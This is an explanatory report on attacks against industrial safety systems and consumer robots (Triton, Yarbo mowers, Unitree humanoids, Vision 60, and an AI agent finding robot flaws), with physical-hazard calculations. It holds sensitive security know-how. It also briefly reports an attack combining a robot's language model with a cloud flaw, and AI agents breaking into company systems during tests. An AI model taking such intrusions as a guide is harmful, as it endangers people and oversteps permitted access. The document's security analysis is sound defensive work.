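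If the failures are independent, the failure of the control layer doesn't change the probability that the safety layer fails, so the second term is 1/1,000. The probability that both fail is then 1/100 × 1/1,000 = 1/100,000, which is very good protection from two fairly ordinary layers.

Suppose an intruder has a 1-in-100 chance of defeating the control layer, and that anyone who does so can also defeat the safety layer, because the same workstation reaches both. The second term becomes 1, and the joint risk is 1/100 × 1 = 1/100. That is 1,000 times the accidental risk, although neither layer has become less reliable against accidents. A better safety controller that failed accidentally only once in 10,000 demands would reduce the accidental risk to one in a million, but the risk from this intruder would still be 1 in 100.

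The comparison assumes that an intruder is present, which is rare at most plants, but even rare attacks can matter. If an intruder with these odds were present on one demand in 1,000, attacks would add 1/1,000 × 1/100 = 1/100,000 to the risk, as much as all accidental double failures combined.

An intruder's chance of success is also hard to express as a fixed value because, unlike a pump failure, an intrusion involves people who can learn from failed attempts. The Saudi intruders came back with a revised version of their software. Even without learning anything, someone who could make 70 independent attempts, each with a 1-in-100 chance of success, would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once. In practice, though, each failed attempt may alert the defenders, as the August shutdown did.

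Redundant processors inside the safety layer protect against the failure of one, but not against someone who changes the program on all of them. Triton spread from one safety controller to others, which shows that extra devices may add little protection when they share a design and a network. An emergency stop that an outsider can release remotely, as on the Yarbo yard robots, has similarly lost its independence.

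The remedies specific to this case are meant to restore the safety system's separation from other systems. The FBI recommends isolated safety networks, one-way links that let data out but no commands in, regular checks of the physical keys, and an alarm whenever a controller is in program mode. ICS-CERT cautioned that none of the measures it had considered would stop the malware in all circumstances.

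### Attacks on industrial equipment since 2024

Such attacks appear to be growing more common. Muncaster (2026), in *OT Incidents Hit a Third of Industrial Organizations, SANS Finds*, reports that the training organisation SANS Institute recorded its largest single-year increase in incidents. Incidents can be counted even if they affected no machinery, so the figure is a poor measure of physical danger.

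The most serious confirmed attack of 2025 and 2026 was probably the one on French food shops early on 12 October 2026, when attackers took remote control of refrigeration systems at about 700 stores. Temperatures reached 50 °C for about six hours, according to ABC News' *France blames Iran for last month's cyberattack on supermarket fridges* (2026). A refrigerator that is switched off warms only to room temperature, so some of the equipment must have been producing heat. *France blames Iran for fridge cyberattacks, says some caused fires* (Martin, 2026) reports that French authorities counted at least 15 fires. The authorities blamed a cyber unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Iran routinely denies such operations.

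Fifteen fires in commercial buildings put people at risk, including firefighters and anyone living upstairs, though neither account mentions an injury. The hour probably helped, since most shops would have been empty. In early November, another wave of attacks hit businesses in at least 11 European countries and three sites of France's national blood service. The attackers tried to overheat the blood stores, but ABC News reports that the attempt was stopped before it damaged any blood products.

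An attack in Poland on 29 December 2025 used methods closer to those in the Saudi case. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* traces the attack from a wind farm to a heat and power plant that serves about 50,000 residents. The intruder crossed a private mobile network on which any device could contact any other, the same weakness that had exposed the Jeep on Sprint's network. The intruder then used a controller at the plant that still had its default password to stop other controllers and lock them with a new password. This shut down a steam turbine and a water treatment system.

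Customers kept their heat and electricity because the operators reacted quickly, so the attack does not seem to have endangered anyone directly. A long loss of heating in late December could have put people in danger. Staff at first blamed a contractor's mistake because maintenance was under way. CERT Polska, the national response team, suspected an attack only because it knew of others the same day.

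A small British power generator also went offline for four days in July 2026. *Suspected Iran-linked attack knocked UK power plant offline for days* (Zorz, 2026) reports that a minister confirmed a cyber incident, but the link to Iran is only suspected and the outage did not noticeably affect the national power supply.

Attacks simpler than Triton can also release toxic gas or damage infrastructure. In 2024 hackers shut off the refrigeration at a meatpacking plant near Los Angeles, and an ammonia leak forced the workers to evacuate, according to Meduza's *Russia-linked hackers are exploiting poorly secured industrial systems to sabotage factories* (2026), a summary of a Bloomberg investigation. That December, in the Danish village of Tureby, an attack on a water pump's controller, which had the password 1234, cut off water to 450 homes and then raised the pressure until underground pipes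 burst.

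## Yarbo yard robots, 2026: one shared password for a whole fleet

On 7 May 2026 the security researcher Andreas Makris published flaws in yard robots made by Yarbo. The flaws exposed thousands of robots at once because Yarbo had given every machine the same administrator password, whereas the intruders in the Triton case had to tailor their software to one plant. Makris, who was in Germany, had also driven one of the robots onto a reporter in the United States.

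### The machine

The 90 kg (200-pound) mower in the earlier example is one version of this robot, a tracked base unit that pushes or pulls an attachment such as a mower, trimmer, leaf blower or snow blower. Hollister (2026), in *A hacker ran me over with a robot lawn mower*, reports a price of $5,000 and notes that the same base drives every attachment, so a flaw in the base may affect all of them. Yarbo, a trade name of Hanyang Tech in Shenzhen, started in 2015 as a maker of robot snow blowers.

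The base contains a full Linux computer and, according to Kaspersky's *Yarbo's robot mower* (2026), four cameras, one on each side. An intruder who controls the computer can therefore both move the machine and see who is near it.

### How the weaknesses combined

Makris found the root password in the robot's firmware. Anyone who examined the firmware of one robot could learn the password for all of them. Changing the password protected an owner only until the next firmware update, which restored the default.

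An attacker who has the password still needs to reach the robot's login, and home routers normally block connections that start from the internet. Yarbo's robots got around this by keeping a connection open to the company's servers, through which its engineers could log in to diagnose faults. *CVE-2026-7413* (2026), a disclosure record from Austin Hackers Anonymous (AHA!), classifies this remote access as a backdoor. Yarbo had not documented it, owners could not switch it off in the settings, and it remained after a factory reset. If an owner deleted it, the robot routinely restored it at startup.

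Commands also travelled through messaging services, one of which ran inside the robot and, like the service in the Jeep's entertainment unit, accepted requests from the network without a password. AHA!'s *CVE-2026-7415* (2026) warns that anyone who was on the same network or came in through the backdoor could use this service to send commands to the robot's actuators.

Another messaging service, in Yarbo's cloud, connected the robots to their owners' phones. Markus Lassfolk of the security company Truesec reported two flaws in it, which the US cybersecurity agency CISA published on 11 June in *Yarbo Android/iOS Mobile Application and Cloud Infrastructure* (2026). Every copy of the phone app contained the same login for the service, and the service did not check which robots a login was entitled to use. Anyone with a valid login could read the reports of every Yarbo robot in the world and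 send commands to any of them by its serial number, which the reports included.

Fixing one of these errors leaves the other in place. Authentication establishes who is connecting, and authorisation decides what that person may do. A hotel that gives each guest a different key is still insecure if every key opens every room. According to NIST's *CVE-2026-7368 Detail* (2026), one stolen login could still have given access to the whole Yarbo fleet even after the company removed the shared login from the app.

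The usual severity scores understate the danger when such flaws are combined. AHA! rated the backdoor 7.2 out of 10, partly because the scoring method treated a privileged login as a prerequisite, but the shared password provided one. Scoring flaws one at a time, like testing a mower's circuits one fault at a time, misses what an intruder can do by using several together.

A shared password also reduces the effort needed to attack each robot. Suppose the password takes 100 hours to find. An attacker might need a similar effort for each robot if every one had its own password, but 100 hours spread over 11,000 robots with the same password is about 33 seconds per robot.

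### What happened in the demonstration

In a video call with Sean Hollister, a senior editor at *The Verge*, Makris first interrupted a robot that was mowing in upstate New York and steered it with an on-screen joystick while its camera showed the house in the background. He could also retrieve owners' email addresses, Wi-Fi passwords and exact locations. Hollister checked this by visiting two owners, and one of them, Wayne Yu, confirmed that the passwords were his.

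The other owner, a retired network architect named Matt Petach, let them use his robot for a physical test. Makris was in Germany, nearly 6,000 miles away, and Petach joined the video call from Southern California, so Hollister was the only person at the house. Makris took control of the robot while it was idle and while it was mowing, and Hollister then lay down in its path.

The blades were not spinning, and Makris drove the robot in reverse so that its tracks would reach Hollister before the blades. It kept going when it touched him, climbed onto his chest and pinned him to the ground until Makris moved it away. Hollister later wrote that the test had been less safe than he expected. Kaspersky reports that nobody was hurt.

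Several retellings get details about the people involved wrong. Malwarebytes' *Yarbo responds to robot flaws that could mow down their owners* (2026) describes Makris being run over by his own mower. OECD's *Hacker Exploits Security Flaws in Yarbo Robot Lawnmowers* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, correctly identifies the editor in its AI-generated summary, but the explanation below it puts the researcher in the mower's path. TechRadar places Hollister in Germany.

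Hollister estimated that the first hundred pounds of the robot's weight were on him when Makris backed off. That is a force of about 440 newtons, regardless of how slowly the robot arrived. A slow machine can still crush someone if it keeps driving after contact, so kinetic energy is a poor guide to this hazard.

In Kaspersky's test, nothing stopped the robot when someone drove it backwards by remote control. Kaspersky concludes that the robot has no hardwired protection against driving into things, but one test cannot support so broad a claim, because the protection might differ when the robot drives forwards or on its own. The blades were not turning, so the test also could not show whether they would have stopped when the machine tilted, as the European mower standard requires.

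### How many machines

Published counts of the robots range from about 5,000 to over 11,000, mostly because they cover different areas. Hollister saw a map of around 5,400 robots in the United States and Europe, and reports that Makris was tracking more than 11,000 worldwide. TechSpot gives about 11,000 in all, with roughly 5,000 in the United States. The two accounts are consistent if most of the robots on the map were in the United States.

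Kaspersky's figure of 6,000 robots when Makris published is harder to reconcile. It may count only robots connected at that moment, since a switched-off robot does not report to the company's servers.

The best estimate seems to be that Makris could identify more than 11,000 robots. ACS, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, reports that the flaws let him take control of that many, which is plausible given the shared password. He drove far fewer, and Hollister's account describes him driving only two.

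### Could a remote command release the emergency stop?

The robot has a red emergency stop button at the rear. Makris told Hollister that if someone pressed it, an attacker could send a command to release the stop. Kaspersky also attributes the claim to Makris and adds that the attacker would need root access. TechSpot and Malwarebytes repeat the claim without offering separate evidence.

The vulnerability records neither confirm nor refute the claim, because neither AHA! nor CISA mentions the emergency stop. Their most relevant finding, from AHA!, is that an outsider could command the actuators and alter the robot's configuration. That makes the claim more plausible, but a command to a motor has no effect if the button has cut the motor's power. Hollister does not describe anyone pressing the button during the demonstration.

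In its manual for the base unit, Yarbo tells owners to press the emergency stop button if the machine vibrates unusually, and to remove the battery if the vibration continues. To turn the robot off, Yarbo (2024) tells them to press the button and then unplug the battery, so the button evidently does not switch off the whole machine. This need not be a fault, because a good emergency stop can cut power to the motors and leave the computer running.

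In *Yarbo stuck in emergency mode*, a thread on the company's forum, an owner complains that a robot reported an emergency stop when nobody had pressed the button. This could mean that the software keeps its own record of whether the robot is stopped, or that the switch was broken.

Makris is probably right, since he had root access to the robots and Yarbo did not contest the claim. But it is one researcher's statement, and the public descriptions do not show how the button is wired.

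The wiring matters because a stop button that depends on software may fail after a break-in. If the button only signals the controller, then in the notation used earlier its signal is one more reading in o, and an intruder who can change θ can make the controller ignore it. If the button opens a switch in the motors' power supply, the motors get no current whatever u is, and no change to the software can close the switch again.

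A person whose foot is under the robot can start to pull free if pressing the emergency stop button cuts the power. If the button only sends a signal to the software, an attacker watching through the cameras could restart the tracks while the button is still pressed.

For the same reason, the person who releases a stop should be standing next to the machine. The University of Hertfordshire's *Releasing the emergency stop*, a guide to one of the university's research robots, requires users to clear the area and then release the buttons by hand. It warns that a released robot may immediately set off for its previous destination. The robot also stops if it loses contact with its wireless stop button, so jamming the radio link would stop the robot rather than disable the protection.

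A hardwired button would not have made the demonstration safe, because someone pinned under the robot might be unable to reach it and a child might not know what it does. To protect them, the robot must stop by itself on contact, using a circuit that an intruder cannot reprogram.

### Yarbo's reply and the fixes

Makris first contacted Yarbo on 12 April. He found no security contact, and the company told him that his robot remained "completely secure and under your exclusive control". He published 25 days later without waiting for a fix. Security researchers generally avoid doing this because it also informs attackers. He argued that the company had built in the backdoor deliberately and would not change it without public pressure.

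Yarbo (2026) replied the next day in a statement signed by its co-founder, Kenneth Kohlmann. He called the core technical findings accurate, apologised, and accepted that the company's first response had not reflected how serious they were. Yarbo had already disabled the remote-access connections and reset the root passwords. This quick change after weeks of reassurance supports Makris's judgement about public pressure, although owners were exposed in the meantime. CISA said in June that it knew of no attacks using the flaws it had published.

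Kohlmann disputed some details. He said the robot restored deleted files to protect against accidental damage, and its automatic restart of the remote connection was not a separate flaw. He also said some findings concerned old servers, test settings or versions made for particular dealers, rather than the robots Yarbo was currently selling.

The last point has limited force, because the backdoor was in firmware released only weeks before. AHA!'s *Persistent undocumented backdoor access in Yarbo robot* (2026) lists every version up to 2.3.9 as affected, and that version dates from April 2026. The design itself may have been old. Kohlmann traced the problems to "historical design choices", and in *Here is Yarbo's promise to fix the robot mower* (2026), Hollister reports asking Yarbo what share of its robots used the older services.

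Yarbo at first planned to keep the remote connection for its own staff to use with the owner's permission. By 11 May, Kohlmann had told Hollister (*Yarbo says it will remove the intentional backdoor*, 2026) that robots would in future have no remote access unless the owner chose to install it, and that each robot would soon have its own root password. The first 1,000 robots had received updated firmware by then.

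In its next update, Yarbo (2026) said it had retired the old root password, revoked the shared logins for remote access and removed the fixed login from the app. It was still working on separate credentials for each robot. By June, Yarbo reported that each robot used its own certificate to connect to the cloud, and that users could send commands only to robots they owned or had permission to use. The limit on commands matters most for the fleet, because a stolen login should now expose only the robots that the login's owner could already control.

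The June fixes apply to firmware 3.13.11 and app version 3.18.6. Yarbo's cloud can enforce the new permissions for everyone at once, much as Sprint's block protected every Jeep. Firmware updates, however, reach a robot only when it connects to the internet, so a robot kept offline for safety stays on the old firmware.

In the June update, Yarbo does not say whether each robot has its own root password or whether remote access is now optional. It has not mentioned the emergency stop in any of these statements. Kaspersky wrote in July that it was still unclear whether Yarbo had fixed all the flaws. Hollister points out that outside checks may also become harder, because measures that keep intruders out of the robots also block independent researchers. Yarbo has since published a *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, which may help because it offers legal protection to researchers who report flaws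 under its rules.

### The same kind of error in a robot vacuum

A few months earlier, Sammy Azdoufal had made thousands of DJI Romo robot vacuum cleaners identify themselves to him and follow his commands. TechSpot dates this to February 2026 and puts the number at over 10,000 devices. Hollister compares it to the Yarbo case because in both, access to one robot gave access to the rest.

The two fleets were about the same size, but the vacuums could cause far less injury. A 4 kg vacuum moving at 0.3 m/s, for example, has 0.18 joules of kinetic energy, compared with 45 joules for the mower at its top speed, and the vacuum has no cutting blades. It could trip someone at the top of a staircase, but the main danger is to privacy because it moves around inside a home.

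Severity scores largely fail to reflect this difference. The basic score that AHA! and CISA used rates how far a flaw exposes data, lets an attacker alter it, or puts a system out of action. It does not account for the machine's weight or whether it has blades, so the same cloud error could score 9.8 in both a vacuum cleaner and a mower. Petach thought owners should judge the mower as they would a power tool, and compared its weak security to a chainsaw without a handguard.

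## Unitree robots, 2025–2026: takeover by radio and spread from robot to robot

Makris reached the Yarbo robots through the manufacturer's servers. Less than eight months earlier, in September 2025, he and two other researchers had published a way to take over walking robots made by the Chinese company Unitree. That attack required only a nearby Bluetooth radio, with no internet connection. Because the robots have Bluetooth radios themselves, a hijacked robot could in principle take over others nearby.

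The attack affected two humanoids, the G1 and the H1, and two four-legged robots, the Go2 and the B2. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) called it the first major public exploit of a commercial humanoid, as far as the magazine knew. Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, founder of the robot security company Alias Robotics, told the magazine that researchers concentrate on Unitree mainly because its robots are affordable and easy to buy. The number of flaws found in Unitree robots is therefore weak evidence that other makes are safer.

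### Why set-up uses Bluetooth

A new robot has no Wi-Fi connection and usually no keyboard for typing a password, so the owner's phone sends it the network's name and password over Bluetooth. The robot has to accept this message from a phone it has never connected to before, which makes it hard to tell the owner from a stranger. A manufacturer can print a different code on each robot, or open the set-up channel only for a few minutes after someone presses a button.

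Unitree encrypted the set-up messages with the same key on every robot, and Makris had published that key in July. The identity check was a fixed word, also the same on every robot. Anyone who passed the check could send a network name and password, which the robot handed to its operating system without checking their contents. If they included a command, the robot ran it with root access.

The researchers named the attack UniPwn. All three errors are common, and correcting any of them would have helped. AHA!'s *CVE-2025-35027* (2025) points out that a proper identity check would have kept strangers out, although any authorised user could still have gained root access.

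AHA! lists tests on several firmware versions of the G1 and the Go2. NVD's *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), an entry in the US vulnerability database, records that all four models share firmware, and the claim about the H1 and the B2 seems to rest on this. The researchers' published demonstration only restarted a robot. Makris said an attacker could also install hidden software that starts with the robot and blocks firmware updates. Root access would normally allow this.

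The researchers first wrote to Unitree in May 2025. In July the company indicated that a fix might take years and then stopped replying. On 29 September, nine days after the researchers published, Unitree said it had completed most of the fixes and would soon release them. AHA! found on 7 October that recent updates had not removed the flaw.

### The Alias Robotics study of the G1

For *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot*, Mayoral-Vilches (2025) took a G1 apart, examined its software and recorded its network traffic. He found more protection than UniPwn suggests. The robot encrypted its configuration files and generated new passwords each time it started. He thought its security design was probably the most elaborate in any commercial robot, but one layer of the encryption used the same key in every G1.

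In a shorter account in *Cybersecurity AI*, Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025) credit the G1 with having no secrets built into its software. This seems to conflict with the shared keys they describe in the same paper.

The researchers observed the G1 sending status reports to outside servers every five minutes without telling its user. The reports included battery readings and the torque and temperature of every joint. They also warn of covert recording, but the evidence for that is weaker because they found sound and video channels inside the robot and could not confirm that it sent their contents out. An AI hacking program they ran on the robot prepared attacks on Unitree's servers, which they chose not to carry out. Nothing in the study made the robot move dangerously.

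The encryption of Unitree's firmware updates is also weak. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-1442* (2026), an outsider could alter an update and a robot would still accept it. The problem appeared to affect all of Unitree's products as of 26 February 2026, though there was no publicly known way to insert an altered update without the owner noticing.

### From root access to the legs

The most important finding for physical safety is that the G1's Bluetooth set-up program runs on the same main computer as the programs that estimate the robot's posture and control its movement. One master service starts and supervises all three. The EDU version, sold for research and teaching, has a second computer for customers' own software, and Unitree keeps customers out of the main one. An intruder who gets in over Bluetooth, however, reaches the main computer. In the Jeep, the researchers still had to reprogram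 a second chip before they could send a command to the brakes, but the G1 has no such barrier between its Bluetooth service and its legs.

A humanoid needs its software to keep correcting its balance to stay upright. An intruder with root access could falsify the posture readings in o, replace the balance rule θ or send joint commands u directly, in the notation used for the mower. The simplest attack would be to stop the balance program, which would make the robot fall.

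Robots In Life, an enthusiasts' website, lists the G1's weight as 35 kg and its walking speed as over 2 m/s. At 2 m/s it has 70 joules of kinetic energy (½ × 35 × 2²), compared with 45 joules for the mower. If it topples and its centre of mass drops by half a metre, the fall releases about 170 joules (35 × 9.8 × 0.5). So a G1 that collapses onto a child could do more damage than one that walks into them.

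An emergency stop that cuts power to the motors is the best protection on a mower, but on a humanoid it also removes the power that keeps the robot upright. Cutting power may still be the better choice. OECD's *Unitree H1 Malfunction* (2025) describes an H1 that began to move erratically during a test, knocked over the computer controlling it, and stopped only when its power was cut completely.

That was a malfunction, with no intruder involved. OECD's *Unitree G1 Humanoid Robot Accidentally Kicks Engineer During AI Motion Test* (2025) describes another, in which a G1 copying a person's movements kicked an engineer and caused him pain. Both accounts come from AI-generated summaries, so the details may be unreliable. But an intruder who controls a robot's limbs could also use them to hurt someone.

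### The demonstrations in Shanghai and Hamburg

In late 2025, security researchers at a conference in Shanghai gave a hijacked G1 a single spoken command, and it hit a mannequin over the head. Activant Capital's *Two Ways to Break a Robot* (2026), an investment firm's article citing the *South China Morning Post*, adds that the attack then spread to nearby robots. OODA Loop's *Single voice command exposes humanoid robots to hijacking and cascading attacks* also reports the spread and identifies the conference as GEEKCon. Both accounts are second-hand, and neither says how many robots the attack reached or whether any of those robots passed it on.

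In a similar attack, Shipei Qu of the security company Darknavy took about a minute to gain control of a Unitree humanoid, according to Qiao (2025) in *Robots Can Be Hacked in Minutes, Chinese Cybersecurity Experts Warn*. The robot stopped responding to its controller and rushed at a reporter, swinging its fist. Qu's colleague Xuangan Xiao said that an attacker first takes control remotely, then bypasses the official remote control and drives the motors directly. Any limits built into the remote control would then no longer apply.

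Qiao also quotes a robotics engineer, Lin Yipei, on why such access exists. About 80% of Unitree's four-legged robots went to research, education and consumers in 2024, and manufacturers often left remote login and low-level motor control open for developers. Carmakers usually switch these functions off before selling a car.

In December 2025 Qu and Xiao, with Zikai Xu, presented their work at the 39th Chaos Communication Congress, a hackers' conference in Hamburg. heise's *39C3* describes two recorded demonstrations. In one, the researchers took over a G1 through the radio link to its handheld remote, which had no encryption and very weak authentication. In the other, a G1 punched a test dummy in response to a spoken codeword. The second demonstration closely resembles the one in Shanghai, so the two probably came from the same work.

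The punches depended on altered firmware. Unitree uses software to block some movements on the cheapest G1, and the researchers spent two weeks working out how to remove the block. Like the Jeep's low-speed rule, such a limit protects bystanders only while the manufacturer's software is intact.

In the abstract for their talk *Skynet Starter Kit*, Qu, Xu and Xiao also describe a route over the internet that combined an attack on the robot's language model with a flaw in Unitree's cloud service. They say it could give complete control of any Unitree robot that was online, but the specific results they list are root access, live camera pictures and use of the speaker. Control of the legs should follow, given how the G1's main computer is organised, but they do not claim in the abstract to have moved a robot this way.

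heise describes a coordinated network of thousands of hijacked robots as a theoretical possibility. Even the number of robots that could join one is uncertain. The speakers put G1 sales at over 50,000, while Activant Capital later reported that Unitree had shipped just over 37,000 robots of all kinds. The speakers' figure looks too high.

Unitree told the researchers that it could fix the radio link only in its next generation of hardware. If so, every G1 already sold will remain vulnerable to this attack as long as it uses the handheld remote.

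### UniBLEed

By 2026 each G1 had its own Bluetooth key instead of sharing one with the whole fleet, and a phone had to get that key from Unitree's cloud service. The security researcher Olivier Laflamme spent about three months on the robot and found a way around this, which he published in August 2026 under the name UniBLEed.

Paganini (2026), in *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next*, explains that any nearby device could request an encrypted copy of the robot's key. Unitree's cloud service would decrypt the copy for anyone with a free account, without checking that the account belonged to the robot's owner. Yarbo's cloud service had the same flaw, which let anyone with a valid login control any robot. With the key, Laflamme could use the Wi-Fi set-up functions, and a memory error in the Bluetooth program then gave him root access. He also found a separate route through the robot's chat service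 that required a connection to the robot's internal network.

Laflamme carried out the attack on real robots. He also listed what an intruder could do next, including switching off collision detection on a machine he put at about 90 pounds (41 kg). This seems a reasonable inference from root access, particularly since The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) confirms that the Bluetooth route reaches the computer that controls walking. But Paganini describes no test in which Laflamme disabled collision detection and drove the robot into something.

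Unitree handled this report much better than the earlier one. It fixed the cloud service within about two months and paid Laflamme $5,000, and he praised how it worked with him. Since July 2026, an account can retrieve a key only for a robot registered to it. It is less clear whether Unitree has fixed the flaws in the robot itself. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76640* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists G1 EDU firmware up to version 1.5.2 as vulnerable, and at the end of August The Hacker News could not find a confirmed fixed version. Anyone who collected a robot's key before July could presumably still use it, unless Unitree has changed the keys.

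### Could a worm spread between robots?

Makris and his colleagues said that a robot infected through UniPwn could scan for other Unitree robots and compromise them without human help, which would make the exploit a worm. The shared key made this plausible, because an infected robot would already hold everything it needed to enter the next one. AHA! imagined an attacker who captures a police robot during a hostage incident and walks it towards others. Police in Nottinghamshire, England, were testing a Go2 at the time.

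The best evidence for robot-to-robot infection comes from Laflamme and involves two robots in the same room. It shows that one compromised G1 can attack another. A third robot would be needed to show that the second could pass the infection on, and even a three-robot test would show little about how an infection would spread in a warehouse.

Whether a worm keeps going depends on how many others each infected robot infects before someone cleans it. Call that number R:

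R = contacts before clean-up × vulnerable share × success rate

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an infected robot comes within range of four others before its owner notices. Half of them run vulnerable firmware, and the attack works on half of those. Each infected robot then infects R = 4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1 other on average, which is the threshold between an outbreak dying out and growing. With eight contacts, R would be 2, and the tenth round of infection would add about 1,000 robots if enough were within reach. With four contacts but half of the vulnerable robots patched, R would be 0.5, and an outbreak that began with one robot would reach two on average, including the first.

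Nobody has published measurements of these quantities for Unitree robots. The vulnerable share was probably close to 1 when UniPwn came out, since AHA! considered every robot of the four models exposed if it ran current firmware. The number of contacts must vary widely. A G1 in a private house may never come near another, while one in a robotics laboratory may be near a dozen all day. Even in the laboratory, the worm would run out of new robots to infect unless someone took an infected one elsewhere or an intruder made it walk out.

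Unitree's cloud fix lowers the success rate of a UniBLEed worm's attempts to spread. The worm needs each new target's key, and since July it can no longer get keys for strangers' robots. It might still spread inside a company that has registered all its robots to one account, if the attacker has taken over that account.

Owners can reduce the number of contacts by switching off Bluetooth and using an isolated Wi-Fi network, as Mayoral-Vilches advised. But he also told IEEE Spectrum that "you need to hack the robot to secure it for real", which is a lot to expect of a school or a police force.

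### Locking out the operator of a Vision 60

An attacker can also make a robot more dangerous by locking out its operator. INCIBE's advisory *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (27 July 2026) describes this problem in a four-legged robot from another manufacturer. One flaw let an attacker on the local network disconnect the operator and prevent them from regaining control. Another let anyone connected to the robot's internal Wi-Fi watch its cameras, direct its movements and operate its emergency stop without logging in.

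An operator who saw the robot walking towards someone might then be unable to stop it from the control tablet. The advisory does not say whether an attacker could also release an emergency stop that someone had triggered, or whether the robot has a stop button that works without the network.

INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2025), an advisory on an earlier software version, had already warned that an attacker could impersonate the control tablet and take full control of the robot over Wi-Fi or the mobile network. INCIBE knew of no solution in either case.

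The University of Hertfordshire's robot stops automatically if it loses contact with its operator. This kind of stop would not protect against an attacker who cuts off the operator and sends convincing signals in their place, unless the robot can verify who is sending them.

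## Three consumer robots, 2026: AI agents that find the flaws

Olivier Laflamme spent about three months finding a way to break into the Unitree G1. He also co-wrote, with seven others, a March 2026 study in which an AI agent helped find 38 flaws in three other robots in about seven hours. In it, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues conclude that robots are no longer protected by a shortage of people who know how to attack them.

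The robots were the Hookii Neomow, a lawn mower; the Hypershell X, a powered exoskeleton whose two motors help the wearer walk; and the HOBOT S7 Pro, a window cleaner that holds itself to the glass by suction. Their makers are in China and Taiwan.

### How the agent examined the robots

The researchers used CAI (Cybersecurity AI), an open-source program from Alias Robotics that uses language models to plan and run security tests. They gave it access to each robot and the product's name, but no manuals or earlier research. CAI looked for network and radio connections, tested them for weaknesses, and wrote programs to exploit any it found. A human operator guided the work and intervened when tests reached the makers' servers. This was a sensible precaution, since AI agents have broken into real companies' systems during other tests.

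The work still involved live systems. CAI retrieved a list of other customers' mowers from Hookii's server, and a script fetched 20 messages from Hypershell's support mailbox. The researchers tried to contact the makers only after the assessments.

They counted 9 flaws in the mower, 12 in the exoskeleton and 17 in the window cleaner, and rated 30 of the 38 as critical or high. The totals are a poor way to compare the machines because the window cleaner's 17 include two failures to meet data protection rules and an app whose code was easy to read, and the mower's 9 include its unencrypted traffic twice.

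### What an intruder could do with each machine

The mower had a debugging service that gave CAI root access without a password. The mower also stored credentials for Hookii's messaging server that were identical on every Hookii robot, and the server still had its default administrator login. CAI used these to list 267 connected mowers and confirmed in working tests that it could send commands to any of them. This is the same error that Yarbo made.

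The original study does not describe driving a mower or starting its blades. Mayoral-Vilches (2026) later wrote in *Certifying Ghosts* that the agent had overridden the mower's safety functions and boundary, but the study reports no such test. He also attributed all 38 flaws to the mower.

An intruder with root access could presumably override the mower's boundary by editing the stored list of coordinates that defines it. The mower might then carry on across a patio with its blades turning. If the tip of a blade is 10 cm from the centre of a disc that turns 2,800 times a minute, it moves at 2π × 0.1 × 2,800/60 ≈ 29 m/s, about the speed of a car on a motorway. The blades might not stop when someone lifts the mower if that safety function runs through the computer CAI had entered. The study does not address whether it does.

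The exoskeleton accepted a Bluetooth connection from any device in range. The researchers counted 177 commands in the phone app's code, including some that control the motors. They list the lack of any check on these commands as an established flaw, but describe no test in which a motor moved someone's leg. Two other findings are based only on code, with no working exploit. One is an arithmetic error that might reverse a motor setting, and the other is a flaw that might exhaust the memory of whatever program receives the data.

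Suppose a motor applies a torque of 20 newton-metres at the hip through a cuff 0.3 m down the thigh. The force on the leg is 20/0.3 ≈ 67 newtons, roughly the weight of a 7 kg object. Most adults could resist that while standing still, but it might trip them mid-step on a staircase. If an 80 kg wearer falls and their centre of mass drops 0.7 m, the fall releases about 550 joules, 12 times the kinetic energy of the Yarbo mower at its top speed. Nearly all of that energy comes from the wearer's own weight, so a weaker motor would reduce the danger only if it were too weak to upset their balance.

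The evidence of direct control is best for the window cleaner. CAI ran 16 commands on it without logging in, including motor control, movement and a factory reset. The researchers did not switch off the suction while the robot was on a window, but the result is easy to work out. The robot stays up as long as

μF ≥ mg

where F is the force pressing it to the glass, μ is the coefficient of friction, m is its mass and g is the acceleration due to gravity. For a 2 kg robot with μ = 0.5, F must be at least 39 newtons. If the suction motor stops, F drops and the robot slides off. From 10 m up it would reach the ground at about 14 m/s with nearly 200 joules of energy, enough to injure a passer-by badly.

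A safety rope tied inside the room would stop that fall whatever the software did. A backup battery would keep the suction going through a power cut, but not after a command to turn the motor off.

The researchers put the window cleaner's Bluetooth range at up to about 70 m, which would be enough to reach a window from the street. That figure comes from the radio module's datasheet, and walls or a phone's weaker antenna could reduce the range. IOActive's *From Skynet to AI Agents* (2026), by one of the study's co-authors, gives the same range for the exoskeleton, but the study states it only for the window cleaner.

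CAI also showed that the window cleaner's update service would accept unsigned test data, though the researchers did not install altered firmware. They inferred that the window cleaner also had an unlocked maintenance port from the chip's usual settings. A leak of a different company's product data occurred once, and they could not reproduce it.

### Does expertise still protect robots?

In 2017, the co-author who wrote the IOActive account helped find nearly 50 flaws in more than a dozen robots. He says that attackers then needed to know where to look and how a robot's parts fit together, but that this barrier "no longer exists".

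The main evidence is the time saved. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues report that CAI took about 7 hours in total and estimate that experts would have needed 33, or 4.7 times as long. For individual robots, they report that CAI was three to five times as fast. However, they acknowledge that CAI's times were not controlled measurements, and those times include checking most but not all of the flaws.

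An outside team examined the exoskeleton without CAI leading the work and got similar results in about five hours, so skilled people were already fast on at least one of these machines. The researchers write elsewhere of work that would once have taken months, which is hard to reconcile with an estimate of 33 hours, even if several specialists had to share the work.

Saving time is also different from needing less expertise. The people guiding CAI included some of the most experienced robot hackers in the world, and they may have steered it away from dead ends without recording it. The study did not compare beginners with CAI, beginners without it and experts without it on the same robots, which would be needed to test the claim directly.

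The robots were also easy targets. The researchers say that open services and default passwords "do not represent sophisticated attack vectors". An agent that finds an unlocked debugging service in a mower might fail on a machine with signed firmware and separate credentials. The researchers also have a commercial interest in the results, because Alias Robotics builds CAI and sells a defensive product that the study recommends developing further.

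The study is therefore good evidence that an AI agent can save a specialist time on a poorly protected robot, but much weaker evidence that a beginner could do the same work.

### What general-purpose models could do by late 2026

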